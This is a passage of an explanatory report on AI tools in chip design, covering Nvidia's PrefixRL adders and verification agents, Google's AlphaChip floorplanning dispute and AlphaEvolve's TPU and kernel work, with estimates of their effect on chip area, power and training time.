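The first two figures are maximums at very short delays. Over most of the range of delays, the 32-bit adders were only 2 to 8% smaller than the best alternative. The 25% figure comes from Nvidia's *Designing Arithmetic Circuits with Deep Reinforcement Learning* and also describes the best adder. This figure is the most relevant to a real chip, because a design team without PrefixRL would probably have used the commercial tool's adder. Dally's remark fits these figures if "better" means smaller. Roy and colleagues didn't optimize power, because simulating it would have taken too much computing, but Nvidia found that power closely follows area in these circuits.

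An earlier test suggests that the designs carry over to other processes. Roy and colleagues took seven adders from agents trained only with open-source tools and ran them through a commercial tool with an 8-nanometer cell library. The adders could be both smaller and faster than the tool's own adders, except at the shortest delay target.

Unlike many research results in chip design, this one reached a product. Nvidia's Hopper GPUs contain nearly 13,000 instances of circuits designed this way.

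According to Nvidia, training for the 64-bit case took over 32,000 GPU-hours, with 256 CPUs per GPU running the synthesis. The paper describes a run of about five days on 14 GPUs, or 1,680 GPU-hours. If each of the 15 weightings needed a similar run, the total would be about 25,000 GPU-hours, reasonably close to Nvidia's figure.

Newer methods need less computing. Nvidia researchers later obtained better prefix adders with a fraction of the computing by using variational autoencoders, neural networks that learn a compressed description of existing designs and generate new ones from it. *PrefixAgent* (2025) uses a language model and doesn't have to be retrained for each new case, while the learning-based programs in its comparison each sampled 5,000 candidates. *From Generation to Discovery* (2026) used a diffusion model, the type of program behind many image generators, to find an adder 17%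 faster and 18% smaller than Kogge–Stone. Kogge–Stone uses many nodes, so it is an easier baseline to beat than a commercial tool. All of these programs rearrange prefix circuits, whereas Google's AlphaEvolve and OpenAI's work on Jalapeño use language models to rewrite other circuits too.

### What a smaller adder does for a whole chip

Nvidia's example adder occupies 31.4 square micrometers. If it is 25% smaller than the commercial tool's version, that version would occupy about 42. If all 13,000 circuits in Hopper were adders of this size, they would take up 0.41 square millimeters in total and save 0.14. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA GH100* gives the area of the Hopper die as 814 square millimeters, so the saving would be about one part in 6,000. Nvidia hasn't published the mix of circuits, but even if the circuits were ten times as large on average, the saving would be under 0.2%.

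Nvidia could presumably use such circuits more widely. Thirteen thousand circuits is less than one for each of the 18,432 shading units on the full Hopper die, all of which do arithmetic. The die also has 576 tensor cores for multiplying matrices. To estimate the effect of shrinking every adder by 25%, one needs to know how much of the chip is arithmetic circuitry and how much of that circuitry is adders.

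Estimates of arithmetic's share of a chip's area vary widely. Xue and Huang (2025), in *ReGate*, simulated chips modeled on Google's TPUs and found that the matrix arrays account for 8 to 14% of static energy, which circuits leak whether or not they are working. Leakage depends on the amount of circuitry, so this is a rough guide to area. *A Hardware Evaluation Framework for Large Language Model Inference* (2023) modeled Nvidia's older A100 with a quarter of its computing capacity, which made the die 42% smaller. If three quarters of the arithmetic takes up 42% of the die, all of it would take up 56%, but this includes the registers that hold the numbers.

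None of these sources gives the share of the arithmetic circuitry that is adders, so it has to be assumed. It can't be very large, because multipliers make up most of that circuitry. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers requires forming 64 one-bit products and adding them, and most of that adding uses circuits that postpone the carries. Only the last step needs a prefix adder. In the A100 model, one 64-bit floating-point unit occupies 7,116 square micrometers, over 200 times as much as Nvidia's example adder, though the two may be for different manufacturing processes.

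Suppose adders make up a tenth of the arithmetic, which is probably an overestimate. If arithmetic fills 30% of the chip, making every adder 25% smaller saves 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.25, or 0.75% of the chip's area. The saving is 0.25% if arithmetic fills 10% of the chip, and 1.4% if it fills 56%.

Power may matter more than area. In a 2026 lecture for the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*, Dally showed that most of the energy in an experimental Nvidia accelerator goes into arithmetic. *Joule is FLOP* (Liu, Mo and colleagues, 2026) measured a large matrix multiplication on Nvidia's B200, a newer GPU than Hopper, and attributed 17.9% of the energy to moving data. The B200 runs such work at its power limit of about 1,000 watts and lowers its clock speed to stay within that limit, so saving energy lets it run faster. When Liu and colleagues rewrote the multiplication program to use 5.6% less energy,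 it ran 5.19% faster.

If arithmetic uses 60% of the chip's energy and adders use a tenth of that (both figures are assumptions), and if adder power falls in proportion to area, then making the adders 25% smaller saves 1.5% of the energy. The chip would then run large matrix multiplications roughly 1.5% faster. Liu and colleagues got more than three times that speedup from better software on an existing chip.

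The gain in speed mostly disappears while a language model generates its answer, because memory then limits the chip's speed. The A100 version with a quarter of the computing capacity was only 0.1% slower at generating answers, although it took 3.25 times as long to process the user's input. Smaller adders would still save a little power.

A 1.5% gain is also small compared with what Nvidia's engineers have achieved by other means. In his lecture, Dally said that GPU performance had risen 5,000-fold in 12 years, with a factor of 32 from shorter number formats and only a factor of 3 from better manufacturing processes. Halving the length of a number cuts the energy of a multiplication to about a quarter. For AI-designed circuits to have a comparable effect, programs like PrefixRL would have to improve far more of the chip than its adders. With arithmetic at 30% of the chip, even shrinking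 all of it by 25% would save only 7.5% of the chip's area.

Still, Nvidia only had to do PrefixRL's training once, and it can put the resulting circuits in every chip it makes. In a data center with a gigawatt for its GPUs, saving 1% of that power frees 10 megawatts, enough for 10,000 more GPUs at 1,000 watts each. Those GPUs could do the 32,000 GPU-hours of PrefixRL's training in a little over three hours.

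## Google's AlphaChip and AlphaEvolve in the design of TPUs

Google designs TPUs, trains its Gemini models on them, and uses AI to help design the next ones. Google's *3 things to know about Ironwood, our latest TPU* calls this a "continuous loop" between the company's researchers and its hardware. Google has published details of two AI programs it uses in this process. AlphaChip arranges the large blocks on a chip, and AlphaEvolve uses Gemini to rewrite code, including the code that describes circuits.

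### Floorplanning

Besides standard cells, a chip contains macros, which are much larger ready-made blocks, many of them memory arrays. Ariane, a small open-source processor that researchers often use as a test case, has 133 macros and about 100,000 standard cells. Floorplanning means deciding where the macros go. The standard cells then have to fit into the remaining space.

Suppose a memory block sits between an arithmetic unit and the other memory blocks that supply it. Many wires have to go around it, which makes them longer, so signals arrive later and use more power. If too many wires take the same detour, they won't all fit. Moving the block to the edge of the chip could solve this but lengthen the wires to another part. Engineers can't judge a floorplan reliably until software has placed the standard cells and drawn the wires, and then they may have to move the macros and start again.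 Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* says this takes weeks or months of human effort.

### How AlphaChip places blocks

Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google described a floorplanning program in *Nature* in 2021, which Google later named AlphaChip. It treats floorplanning as a game on a grid. First, an ordinary program groups the standard cells into hundreds of clusters. An agent then places the macros one at a time, each at the center of a grid square. When it has placed them all, another ordinary program moves the clusters as if springs pulled connected parts together.

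The software then estimates the total length of the wires, how densely the parts are packed, and how crowded the wiring will be. It combines these estimates into one number, the proxy cost, and a lower number gives the agent a higher reward. The proxy cost stands in for the power, speed and area of the finished block, which take much longer to calculate. It relies on several shortcuts, such as clustering the cells and ignoring exactly where a wire attaches to a macro. *Delving into Macro Placement with Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, found that these shortcuts save a lot of time without making the feedback much worse.

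AlphaChip's agent receives its reward only after it places the last macro. If a layout of Ariane turns out badly, the agent has to work out from a single number which of 133 placements caused the problem, so it needs a great many attempts. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) criticizes AlphaChip for this inefficiency.

To choose a square, the agent needs information about how the macros are connected. This comes from a graph neural network, which processes objects and the links between them. The network starts with a few numbers for each macro or cluster and repeatedly updates them using the numbers of the components wired to it. After several rounds, a memory block's numbers also reflect which parts of the circuit it serves. The same network can process a chip with different macros and wiring, so the agent can apply what it learned on one chip to another.

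Google first trains AlphaChip on older designs, which is called pre-training. According to *Computers Making Computers*, AlphaChip's graph network learned to predict the reward from a set of 10,000 examples. For the main results in *Nature*, the agent trained on 20 TPU blocks for 48 hours, then spent up to six hours on each of the new test blocks. On Ariane, an agent without pre-training needed 48 hours to get close to what the pre-trained agent produced in six.

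According to the *Nature* paper, the resulting floorplans were "superior or comparable to those produced by humans in all key metrics". Work on a block that took weeks or months would then take an afternoon, although engineers still have to prepare the input and check the result.

### Use in successive TPUs

*That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) describes a blind test that Google ran in May 2020 on 20 TPU blocks. The engineer responsible for each block ranked anonymous layouts from AlphaChip, human experts and two leading commercial programs, looking only at measurements of the finished block. Seven other experts then reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip came first most often, followed by the humans. AlphaChip beat one commercial program on 13 blocks and lost on 4, and it beat the other on 15 and lost on 1. Software licenses usually forbid public comparisons of this kind,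 so outsiders can't check the details.

Google's TPU team took a long time to trust the program, even after it was outperforming human experts on paper. Goldie and colleagues list the layouts that it eventually adopted:

| Chip | AlphaChip layouts | Date |
|---|---|---|
| TPU v5e | 10 | Tape-out in August 2020 |
| TPU v5p | 15 | Tape-out in September 2021 |
| Trillium (sixth-generation TPU) | 25 | Tape-out in October 2022 |
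| Axion (a general-purpose processor) | 7 | Adopted in March 2024 |

Google reports that AlphaChip handled a larger share of the blocks in each TPU generation and beat the human experts by a wider margin. Google measured that margin in wire length within blocks, which gives little indication of how much faster or more efficient the whole TPU became.

Google also used AI to design the seventh generation, Ironwood. In a conference talk, Google (2025) listed AI-based arithmetic circuits and floorplan optimization among the chip's features, and ServeTheHome's *Google Ironwood TPU Swings for Reasoning Model Leadership at Hot Chips 2025* (2025) reported that the AlphaChip team had worked on it. This fits the count of four successive generations in Sequoia Capital's interview with Goldie and Mirhoseini. The two now run Ricursive Intelligence and argue that chips and AI models should evolve together.

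### The dispute over AlphaChip

Google has manufactured chips with AlphaChip's layouts, so the program works, but critics dispute whether it works better than older methods. Simulated annealing, a method from 1983 that NVCell uses to arrange transistors, can also arrange macros. If it does this as well as AlphaChip, Google could have made the same TPUs without reinforcement learning, and AlphaChip would contribute little to a feedback loop.

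A second team inside Google raised this objection first, reporting in a 2022 draft that a well-made annealing program beat AlphaChip. A Google committee declined to publish the draft, saying the experiments did not support its conclusions. Goldie and colleagues write that they gave the committee one-line scripts with which AlphaChip did much better than the draft reported and beat the annealing program.

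Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), at the University of California, San Diego, then tested the code that Google had released on public circuits. They too found that annealing and human experts did better than AlphaChip. Andrew Kahng is the senior author of RePlAce, one of the older programs that AlphaChip had outperformed in the *Nature* paper.

Google objected to almost everything about the set-up, and the San Diego group changed much of it for a second round of tests in 2025:

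| | Google, 2021 | First retest, 2023 | Second retest, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 48 hours on 20 TPU blocks | None | Google's pre-trained model, and some of their own |
| Programs collecting practice games | 512 | 26 | 256 |
| GPUs | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Training rounds | | 200 | Usually 400 |
| Process nodes | Below 10 nm | 45 and 12 nm | 45, 12 and 7 nm |

The most serious objection was the lack of pre-training, which Goldie and colleagues compared to judging AlphaGo, Google's Go program, by testing a version that had never seen a game of Go. They added that the group had stopped training too early on all four blocks for which it published training curves, and that its 45-nanometer circuits behave differently from modern ones. For example, in circuits below 10 nanometers, wires become congested at lower densities.

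Cheng and colleagues replied that Google's code lacked pre-training scripts at the time. They also pointed to Google's documentation from January 2022, in which the developers wrote that training from scratch on Ariane gave results as good as or better than those in the paper. Goldie and her co-authors maintain that the code had always allowed pre-training, which only means running the program on several examples. If pre-training is the method's main advantage, a test without it can't refute the *Nature* paper, but Google's documentation gave outsiders a good reason to think they could skip pre-training.

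Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher, went further in his criticism. He cross-checked the *Nature* paper against the second Google team's draft and the first San Diego study. His critique, which contains no new experiments, appeared as a preprint in June 2023 and in *Communications of the ACM*, a computer science magazine, in November 2024. He accused the *Nature* paper of irreproducible research, cherry-picking, misreporting and probable leakage of test data into training. He also suggested that Google may have put inferior layouts into its TPUs to support its own research.

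Goldie and colleagues deny all of this and say Markov offers no evidence for it. Markov cited a whistleblower at Google, but Goldie and colleagues quote a court filing in which the whistleblower admits to having no evidence of fraud. They also point out that Markov co-wrote the unpublished draft without disclosing it in the article, and that he worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software. The suggestion about the TPUs is hard to believe anyway, since Google has far more money at stake in its chips than in the reputation of one paper.

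*Nature* added an editor's note to the paper in September 2023 and started a second round of peer review. According to Goldie and her co-authors, the review ended in April 2024, when the editor wrote that there was "little that actually needs correcting". In September 2024 the journal removed the note and published an addendum in which the Google team explained the method further. Google released the pre-trained model at the same time. The review supports the researchers' honesty, but *Nature* did not have to decide which placement program is best.

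### The second retest

Google's pre-trained model allowed the San Diego group to answer most of the objections. *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, the peer-reviewed version of their work, covers Ariane and two larger processors with 220 and 324 macros, each on three process nodes. The group tested AlphaChip both trained from scratch and with the pre-trained model, and compared it with RePlAce, human experts, an improved annealing program, and a commercial placer from the software company Cadence. They then used Cadence's software to complete every layout and measure the result.

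The San Diego group first had to show that it was running AlphaChip properly. Google had published a reference result for its own 7-nanometer version of Ariane, with scores of 0.098 for wire length, 0.511 for density and 0.868 for congestion. Counting the last two at half weight gives a proxy cost of 0.787. The group's runs reached 0.772 from scratch and 0.761 with pre-training. Both are better than Google's figure, so poor training can't explain AlphaChip's results on this circuit. Annealing reached 0.750, and its wires were 14% shorter than those of the pre-trained AlphaChip.

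Annealing also had the lowest proxy cost, the number AlphaChip learns to reduce, in six of the nine main test cases, and AlphaChip had the lowest in the other three. On finished layouts, Cadence's placer had the shortest wires in eight of nine cases, and in one of them it used 34% less wire than the pre-trained AlphaChip. Human experts also generally beat AlphaChip on the two larger processors. AlphaChip did better than annealing on timing in most of the nine cases, where its signals missed their deadlines by less in total.

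The methods also used very different amounts of computing. For the 220-macro processor at 45 nanometers, the pre-trained AlphaChip used about 21,500 CPU-hours, counting one GPU as ten CPUs. Annealing used about 900, and Cadence's placer fewer than three. At the cloud prices in the paper, running AlphaChip would cost about $2,100 and annealing $36. A company that spends billions on chips can ignore that difference, but it might care about the time. AlphaChip ran for 64 hours and annealing for 11, while the human experts took less than 12 hours per design.

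The long run times don't necessarily contradict the six hours reported in *Nature*. Cheng and colleagues trained for twice the recommended number of rounds, on machines that they estimate trained about 2.6 times more slowly than Google's. Adjusting for both differences reduces the 36-hour run on Ariane to about seven hours.

Pre-training helped less than Google had reported, at least on Ariane, where training from scratch took about as long to reach a good layout. It helped more on a circuit with 532 macros, which the group built by copying Google's Ariane four times. AlphaChip never learned to place this circuit when trained from scratch. It succeeded with Google's pre-trained model after 189 hours, but annealing found a better layout in 10 hours. The result is awkward for Google, which has said that it uses AlphaChip in production on blocks with over 500 macros. However, a block made of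 four copies of a small processor may not resemble anything in a TPU.

The retest also supports a doubt about the proxy cost. The group checked whether 30 good layouts of Ariane at 7 nanometers turned out better after wiring if their proxy cost was lower. The rank correlation was 0.40 for wire length but only 0.05 for the timing of the slowest signal. Ignoring ties, this means that in a random pair of these layouts, the one with the lower proxy cost has shorter wires 70% of the time but better timing only about 53% of the time. Goldie and colleagues accept that such correlations are weak and reply that this is normal in machine learning. Language models, for example, learn by predicting the next word, which is only loosely related to being useful. But annealing uses the same proxy cost, so the proxy's weakness doesn't explain why AlphaChip lost.

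The disagreement over whether AlphaChip benefits from a rough layout that commercial software has produced beforehand has mostly gone away. In 2023 the San Diego group suspected that it did, because the wires in AlphaChip's designs were up to 10% longer without that layout. Google found no such effect on a TPU block, and in 2025 the San Diego group, using newer code and longer training, found none on Ariane either.

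The main disagreement is about Google's own blocks. Cheng and colleagues wrote that, as of November 2025, nobody outside Google had published a successful reproduction of the *Nature* results, and that Google still hadn't released all of its data and code. Google says that a separate internal team reproduced the results before the code was released. It also complains that the critics have withheld their 45-nanometer circuit files, which Goldie and her co-authors requested more than ten times. AlphaChip may well be better on TPU blocks, which resemble its training data and for which Google can adjust the proxy cost. The blind test of 2020 suggests that it was. But on every circuit that both sides can examine, older methods do about as well or better with much less computing.

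The outcome of the dispute matters less for the speed of chip design than for the quality of the layout. Annealing and commercial placers also finish in hours, so a team that switches from manual floorplanning to any of these programs saves most of the weeks that Google credits to AlphaChip. Any added benefit from reinforcement learning would have to come from a better layout.

### How AlphaEvolve works

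AlphaChip has its own small neural network, so a better Gemini model doesn't improve it. But AlphaEvolve relies on Gemini. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues describe it in *AlphaEvolve* (2025) as a program that improves other programs by trial and error.

An engineer supplies a working piece of code, marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change, and writes an evaluator, which is a program that gives any version a score. AlphaEvolve then repeats these steps:

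1. It picks an earlier version from its database, along with a few others that scored well.
2. It sends them to Gemini with their scores and asks for an improvement.
3. Gemini replies with specific replacements for lines of the code.
4. The evaluator runs the new version and scores it. Easy tests come first, so that bad versions fail quickly.
5. Promising versions go into the database, where they can become the starting point for further changes.

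In 2025 AlphaEvolve used two Gemini models, a fast one to try many ideas and a stronger one to occasionally suggest better ones. The method resembles the genetic algorithm in NVCell, but the changes are far less random because a language model makes them. AlphaEvolve needs thousands of suggestions, compared with millions for an earlier Google program of the same kind. Gemini can make mistakes without doing much harm, because the evaluator rejects code that fails its tests. Relying on an automatic evaluator also limits AlphaEvolve to problems where a computer can score the solutions. Novikov and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve performs better with stronger language models, so each new version of Gemini should make it more useful.

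### The TPU circuit

Google's engineers gave AlphaEvolve the RTL of an arithmetic circuit in the TPU's matrix multiplication unit, which they had already optimized heavily, and asked it to reduce the circuit's area and power. It found a simple rewrite that removed unnecessary bits. As an invented example, the product of two 8-bit numbers is at most 255 × 255, or 65,025, which fits in 16 bits. If the RTL reserves 18 bits, the top two are always 0, and their wires and registers are wasted.

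TPU designers confirmed that the new circuit was correct, and Google included it in an upcoming TPU. However, Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that the synthesis tools had independently found the same saving. The finished chip would therefore have been about the same without AlphaEvolve. AlphaEvolve instead produced cleaner source code earlier in the design and showed that Gemini can improve a circuit experts had already worked on.

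Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), published in May, says the program has since become a regular tool in the design of the next TPUs. It quotes Jeff Dean as saying that AlphaEvolve proposed a circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into its next-generation chips. Dean may mean a newer circuit than the one in the earlier demonstration, since that description hardly fits the removal of a few spare bits. The post doesn't name the TPU or give figures for the circuit's area or power. It does report that AlphaEvolve took two days to find better rules for which data a cache (a small, fast memory) should discard when it is full, a related problem on which people had previously needed months.

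Google Cloud, which offers AlphaEvolve to businesses, goes further and tells them the system "accelerated the design of our next-generation TPUs". The cache result makes this plausible for individual tasks, but Google hasn't published dates showing that any TPU was ready sooner.

### The kernel and Gemini's training time

The clearest measurement concerns kernels, small programs that each perform one operation, such as multiplying two matrices, on an AI chip. Large matrices don't fit in the chip's own fast memory, so the kernel divides them into tiles. If each matrix has 1,024 rows and columns, and the kernel computes the answer in square tiles 128 numbers wide, it has to fetch every number in the first matrix eight times, once for each column of tiles. With tiles 256 wide, it fetches each number only four times, but each tile of the answer takes up four times as much of the fast memory.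 The best tile size depends on the shapes of the matrices, the chip, and whatever else is using the memory.

Google's engineers used to write the rules for choosing the tiles by hand. AlphaEvolve searched for better rules, and its evaluator timed each version on real TPUs. The search used half of the matrix shapes that Google's users needed, and the result was tested on the other half. The new rules made the kernel 23% faster on average and reduced Gemini's total training time by 1%. According to Novikov and colleagues, the optimization took days, while engineers had needed several months. Google DeepMind's shorter announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), gives the engineers' time as weeks.

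The 23% speedup cuts the kernel's running time by about 19%. If that saves 1% of the total training time, the kernel originally took up about 5% of it. Even an infinitely fast kernel would have saved only that 5%, so large further gains have to come from other parts of the program.

AlphaEvolve also sped up a kernel by 32% in a model that Google runs on GPUs, and it improved the rules that assign jobs to machines in Google's data centers. The better assignments recover an average of 0.7% of the company's computing capacity, which would otherwise sit idle.

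### The size of one turn

In the kernel example, a Gemini model improved the software that trains Gemini models, and the effect can be quantified. If training takes three months, as Davidson and colleagues assume for a leading model, a 1% reduction saves about 22 hours. Google can start the next model about a day earlier or train the current one slightly longer.

This gain compounds slowly. If each new model cut training time by another 1% and nothing else changed, halving the training time would take 69 models, or about 17 years at three months each. Google can make many improvements between one model and the next, though, and stronger models may find bigger ones. The months of engineering time saved could also matter more than the 1%. Engineers have to tune a new TPU's kernels before it reaches full speed, and if a training run is waiting for that work, AlphaEvolve could bring the run forward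 by much more than a day.

However, the 1% came from better software on TPUs that Google already had, so it belongs to the software loop, one of the three loops that Davidson and colleagues distinguish. Google hasn't published a comparable figure for the chip technology loop, meaning how much sooner or more cheaply it trained Gemini because AI had helped design the TPU. AlphaChip's contribution is known only in terms of layouts and wire length, and the synthesis tools would probably have made any savings from AlphaEvolve's first circuit anyway.

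The gains between TPU generations are much larger. Google's *Our eighth generation TPUs* claims 80% better performance per dollar for the TPU 8i than for its predecessor. Matching that would take nearly 60 successive savings of 1%, although the two figures don't measure quite the same thing. Google attributes much of the improvement to the design of the whole system, including a new network between the chips and a new unit that handles communication on the chip.

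A better layout can occasionally bring a gain of far more than 1%. Norman Jouppi, one of the TPU's main architects, gives an example in *Architectures for the AI Era* (2025). While the third TPU was in development, most of the team was busy getting the second one running, so the engineers could make only limited changes to the third's logic. By improving the physical design, they found room for a second matrix multiplication unit in each core. Together with water cooling, twice the memory per stack and four times as many chips, this gave a system with ten times the performance. If AlphaChip's shorter wires ever freed enough space for another such unit, the effect on Gemini's training would be easy to measure.

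## Nvidia's language models and the slow work of verification

NVCell and AlphaChip help with physical design, and PrefixRL finds smaller circuits, but none of them checks a chip's logic for mistakes. Dally called this checking, known as verification, the "long pole" in the time between a working software model of a new GPU and tape-out. According to PC Gamer, he said Nvidia would like to "collapse" this period and is looking in particular at how AI can prove designs correct more quickly.

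### How states multiply

A queue is a small memory that holds data passing from one part of a chip to another until the receiver is ready. Suppose a queue has four slots of 8 bits each. The slots can hold about 4.3 billion combinations of bits. The queue also records which of the four slots comes next and how many are full, from zero to four, which gives 20 combinations. Multiplying the two gives about 86 billion possible states. At each clock tick, the sender may or may not add a value, the receiver may or may not take one, and the incoming value can be any of 256, so there are 1,024 possible inputs. Trying every input in every state would take 88 trillion tests, or almost three years at a million tests per second.

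Engineers can do much better by ignoring the data, since a queue should treat all values alike. That leaves 20 states and four inputs, or 80 cases. But a chip has many queues, and some mistakes only appear when several of them are in an awkward state at once:

| Queues tested together | Cases | Time at a million tests per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | Less than a thousandth of a second |
| 2 | 6,400 | Less than a hundredth of a second |
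| 5 | 3.3 billion | 55 minutes |
| 10 | 10.7 billion billion | 340,000 years |

Nearly all of these cases are harmless, but nobody knows in advance which ones aren't. Suppose a fault appears only when five particular queues are full in the same tick, and each is full 1% of the time, independently of the others. All five are full once in ten billion ticks. A finished chip running at two billion ticks per second would hit the fault about every five seconds. A simulator that manages a thousand ticks per second for the whole chip would take almost four months to reach it.

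### Simulation, emulation, formal proof and coverage

A simulator is an ordinary program that calculates the value of every signal, tick by tick. Engineers can stop it at any point and look at any signal, which makes it the most convenient way to find the cause of a fault. It is slow because a processor has to imitate billions of circuits that would all operate at the same time in the real chip.

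An emulator is a large machine that engineers configure to behave like the new design. If it runs at a million ticks per second, the fault in the five queues appears in under three hours. Synopsys (2026), one of the main EDA companies, describes how AMD used its emulators for the MI455X, an AI GPU. The models had up to 20 billion gates, and AMD ran the GPU's software on them well before it had any chips. The engineers could also save the emulator's state and return to it, so they didn't have to repeat a long run to examine a fault near its end.

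Formal proof covers cases that nobody has run. To prove that the queue never counts more than four full slots, the software checks that the count is zero when the chip starts, and that if the count is at most four before a tick, the logic can't raise it above four during that tick. Together, these checks prove that the limit holds for every possible sequence of events, however long. However, the software has to analyze every circuit that affects the count. That is easy for one queue, but on a large part of a chip the software may run out of time or memory, so engineers mostly use this method on individual blocks.

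Coverage, the share of listed cases that the tests have reached, helps engineers decide when to stop testing. If the tests have reached 76 of the queue's 80 cases, coverage is 95%, and engineers can write tests for the other four next. One of those might be adding a value to a full queue in the same tick as the receiver takes one out. Even 100% coverage wouldn't prove the queue correct, because whoever listed the cases may have missed one, and a test can reach a case without detecting that the answer is wrong.

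### Few chips work the first time

Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), a survey of 604 people in the industry, found that verification takes roughly half of project time and that most projects are behind schedule. Of the participants, 320 worked on custom chips and the rest on reprogrammable ones.

Harry Foster, the company's chief verification scientist, reports in *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* that only 5% of respondents working on custom chips said their first silicon was good enough for production, down from 14.4% in 2024. If all 320 answered the question, that is 16 people. The figure was 32% in 2020 and 24% in 2022, according to Flaherty's *Astonishing and shocking drop in first silicon success*.

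The decline is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The survey changed how it recruited participants between 2022 and 2024, so only the last two figures are directly comparable. Many of the 2026 participants worked on processors, GPUs and AI accelerators, which are among the hardest chips to get right. Siemens sells verification software, although Foster avoids blaming the decline on any single cause.

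The 5% figure doesn't mean that the other 95% all had mistakes in their logic. SemiWiki's *The State of IC and ASIC Functional Verification* reports that in an earlier edition of the survey, logic faults were the most common reason for another manufacturing run, followed by analog circuits, power consumption, clocking and yield (the share of chips on a wafer that work). A faulty first chip can also still be good enough for engineers to test most of their software on it.

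Before another manufacturing run, or respin, engineers have to find the cause of the fault and verify the changed design. If changing only the wiring fixes the fault, the factory can reuse the transistor masks, which saves some money and time. A single bug can still delay a chip by months, according to a video that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, showed in June 2026 (transcribed in *NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang Delivers Major AI Keynote in Taiwan*).

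One respin could therefore delay a chip by as much time as a faster cell library saves. AI could also get a chip finished sooner without shortening verification, if it found a fault before tape-out that would otherwise have required a respin.

### ChipNeMo and BugNeMo

Nvidia built its first language models for chip design to save engineers' time. It started with the versions of LLaMA 2 that had 7 and 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Meta had released the LLaMA 2 models for anyone to download. Nvidia then trained them further on its own documents. According to Dally, these included the RTL and architecture specifications of every GPU Nvidia had ever designed, which no outside model could have been trained on.

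*How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips* lists three uses that Nvidia described in 2023 for its language models: answering engineers' questions about the hardware, writing short programs in specialized chip-design languages, and summarizing bug reports. The models matched or beat a general-purpose model five times their size on a range of chip-design tasks. At that time, further training on the right documents could make up for a large difference in size.

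Dally's main example of a benefit was answering junior designers' questions, such as how a texture unit (the part of a GPU that applies images to surfaces) works. He said senior designers used to spend an enormous amount of time on such questions, and now junior designers can ask ChipNeMo. He did not say how many hours this saves or how often the answers are wrong.

These models are now mostly of historical interest. Nvidia's current model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, has 550 billion parameters, over 40 times as many as the larger of the two LLaMA models. Nvidia's newer design work also relies on agents, programs in which a language model runs other software and uses the results to choose its next step. Instead of just explaining a queue to an engineer, as ChipNeMo could, an agent can write one, simulate it and try to repair it.

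### ACE-RTL

*ACE-RTL*, by Deng, Yu and colleagues (2026), describes one such agent. Two of the co-authors, Ren and Khailany, also worked on NVCell. The agent consists of a generator, a reflector and a coordinator. The generator writes RTL from a specification, and an open-source simulator runs it against a set of tests. If the design fails, the reflector compares the expected signals with the actual ones and suggests a cause. The coordinator records what the agent has tried and passes the record to the generator for the next attempt. If the same fault survives several attempts, the coordinator discards the design and has the generator start again.

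For example, a test might show that the fifth value written to a four-slot queue overwrote the first. The reflector could identify that the queue's "full" signal stayed at 0 and suggest checking the number the code compares with the count of stored values. The generator might then find that it had written 5 instead of 4.

In the original version, the reflector was Claude 4 Sonnet, a general-purpose model from Anthropic, and the generator was a smaller model that Nvidia had trained on 1.7 million RTL exercises. To make the exercises, Deng and colleagues collected about five million files of public RTL and kept 157,000 good ones. Language models then wrote specifications for these files, removed features from them, or inserted mistakes such as a counter that is off by one. The generator learned to write the missing features and repair the mistakes. Without the rest of the agent, it had a pass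 rate up to 21.45% higher than those of strong general models such as Claude 4 and GPT-5.

The tests come from CVDP, a benchmark with hundreds of problems in writing, changing and checking RTL. In July 2026 Nvidia published results for the same agent with Nemotron 3 Ultra in all three roles, and compared it with two open-weight models from other companies:

| Model | Pass rate alone | Pass rate with ACE-RTL | Average with ACE-RTL over nine kinds of task |
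|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.2 | 44.0% | 94.3% | 92.1% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 68.6% | 97.1% | 95.2% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 65.7% | 100.0% | 97.1% |

The first two columns seem to cover only part of the benchmark, since their scores differ from the averages in the last column. Even so, the agent makes much more difference than the choice of model. It narrows the gap between the best and worst models from almost 25 percentage points to less than 6. Nvidia had trained Nemotron on the same kind of exercises as the earlier generator, but the other two models nearly match it once they can run the tests and try again. Nemotron has a clearer advantage in cost, because it uses 71% less text per attempt than Kimi.

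These scores overstate how well the agent would do on a new chip. In the ACE-RTL paper, the agent gets its feedback from the same tests that decide whether it has passed, so it can keep correcting its design until it passes. An engineer working on a new GPU has no finished set of tests, and writing one is a large part of verification. CVDP includes tasks in which the model writes test inputs, checkers and formal properties, but these too concern small pieces of a chip.

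### Faster computers and fewer engineer-weeks

Cadence (2026), another of the main EDA companies, says that thousands of Nvidia engineers use billions of hours of computing a year to run millions of tests. If these are hours on a single processor core, each billion would keep about 114,000 cores busy all year. The engineers decide what to test, and when a test fails they work out whether the fault lies in the design, the test or the specification. Nvidia is trying to speed up both the computing and the human work, and often mentions the two together in its announcements.

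The computing gain comes from Vera, Nvidia's new general-purpose processor. Simulation and formal proof still run largely on such processors, because they depend on how fast a single core can work through steps that each depend on the one before. In Nvidia's early tests, Vera ran selected jobs in Cadence's formal software and Synopsys's simulator up to 1.5 times as fast as AMD's Epyc processors did, according to *Nvidia Accelerates Chip Engineering With AI Agents* (Burt, 2026). Nvidia is already using Vera to help design its successor, Rosa, which is due in 2028. The company describes this as a continuous feedback loop. The loop doesn't need AI, because the speedup comes from a better processor running conventional software.

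Agents save human work instead. Cadence's ChipStack agent writes tests, runs them on Cadence's simulator and formal software, looks for the cause of each failure and changes the RTL. Nvidia (2026) announced in June that it was the first customer to use ChipStack to verify its own chips autonomously. According to Cadence, this shortens a typical verification loop from five weeks to less than a day, a speedup of more than 40 times. Huang said Nvidia would "hire" hundreds of thousands of these agents to work with its designers.

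Some invented numbers show how the two gains combine. Suppose a five-week loop consists of 28 days in which people write tests and study failures and 7 days in which they wait for simulations. Suppose also that agents can do the human part in one day:

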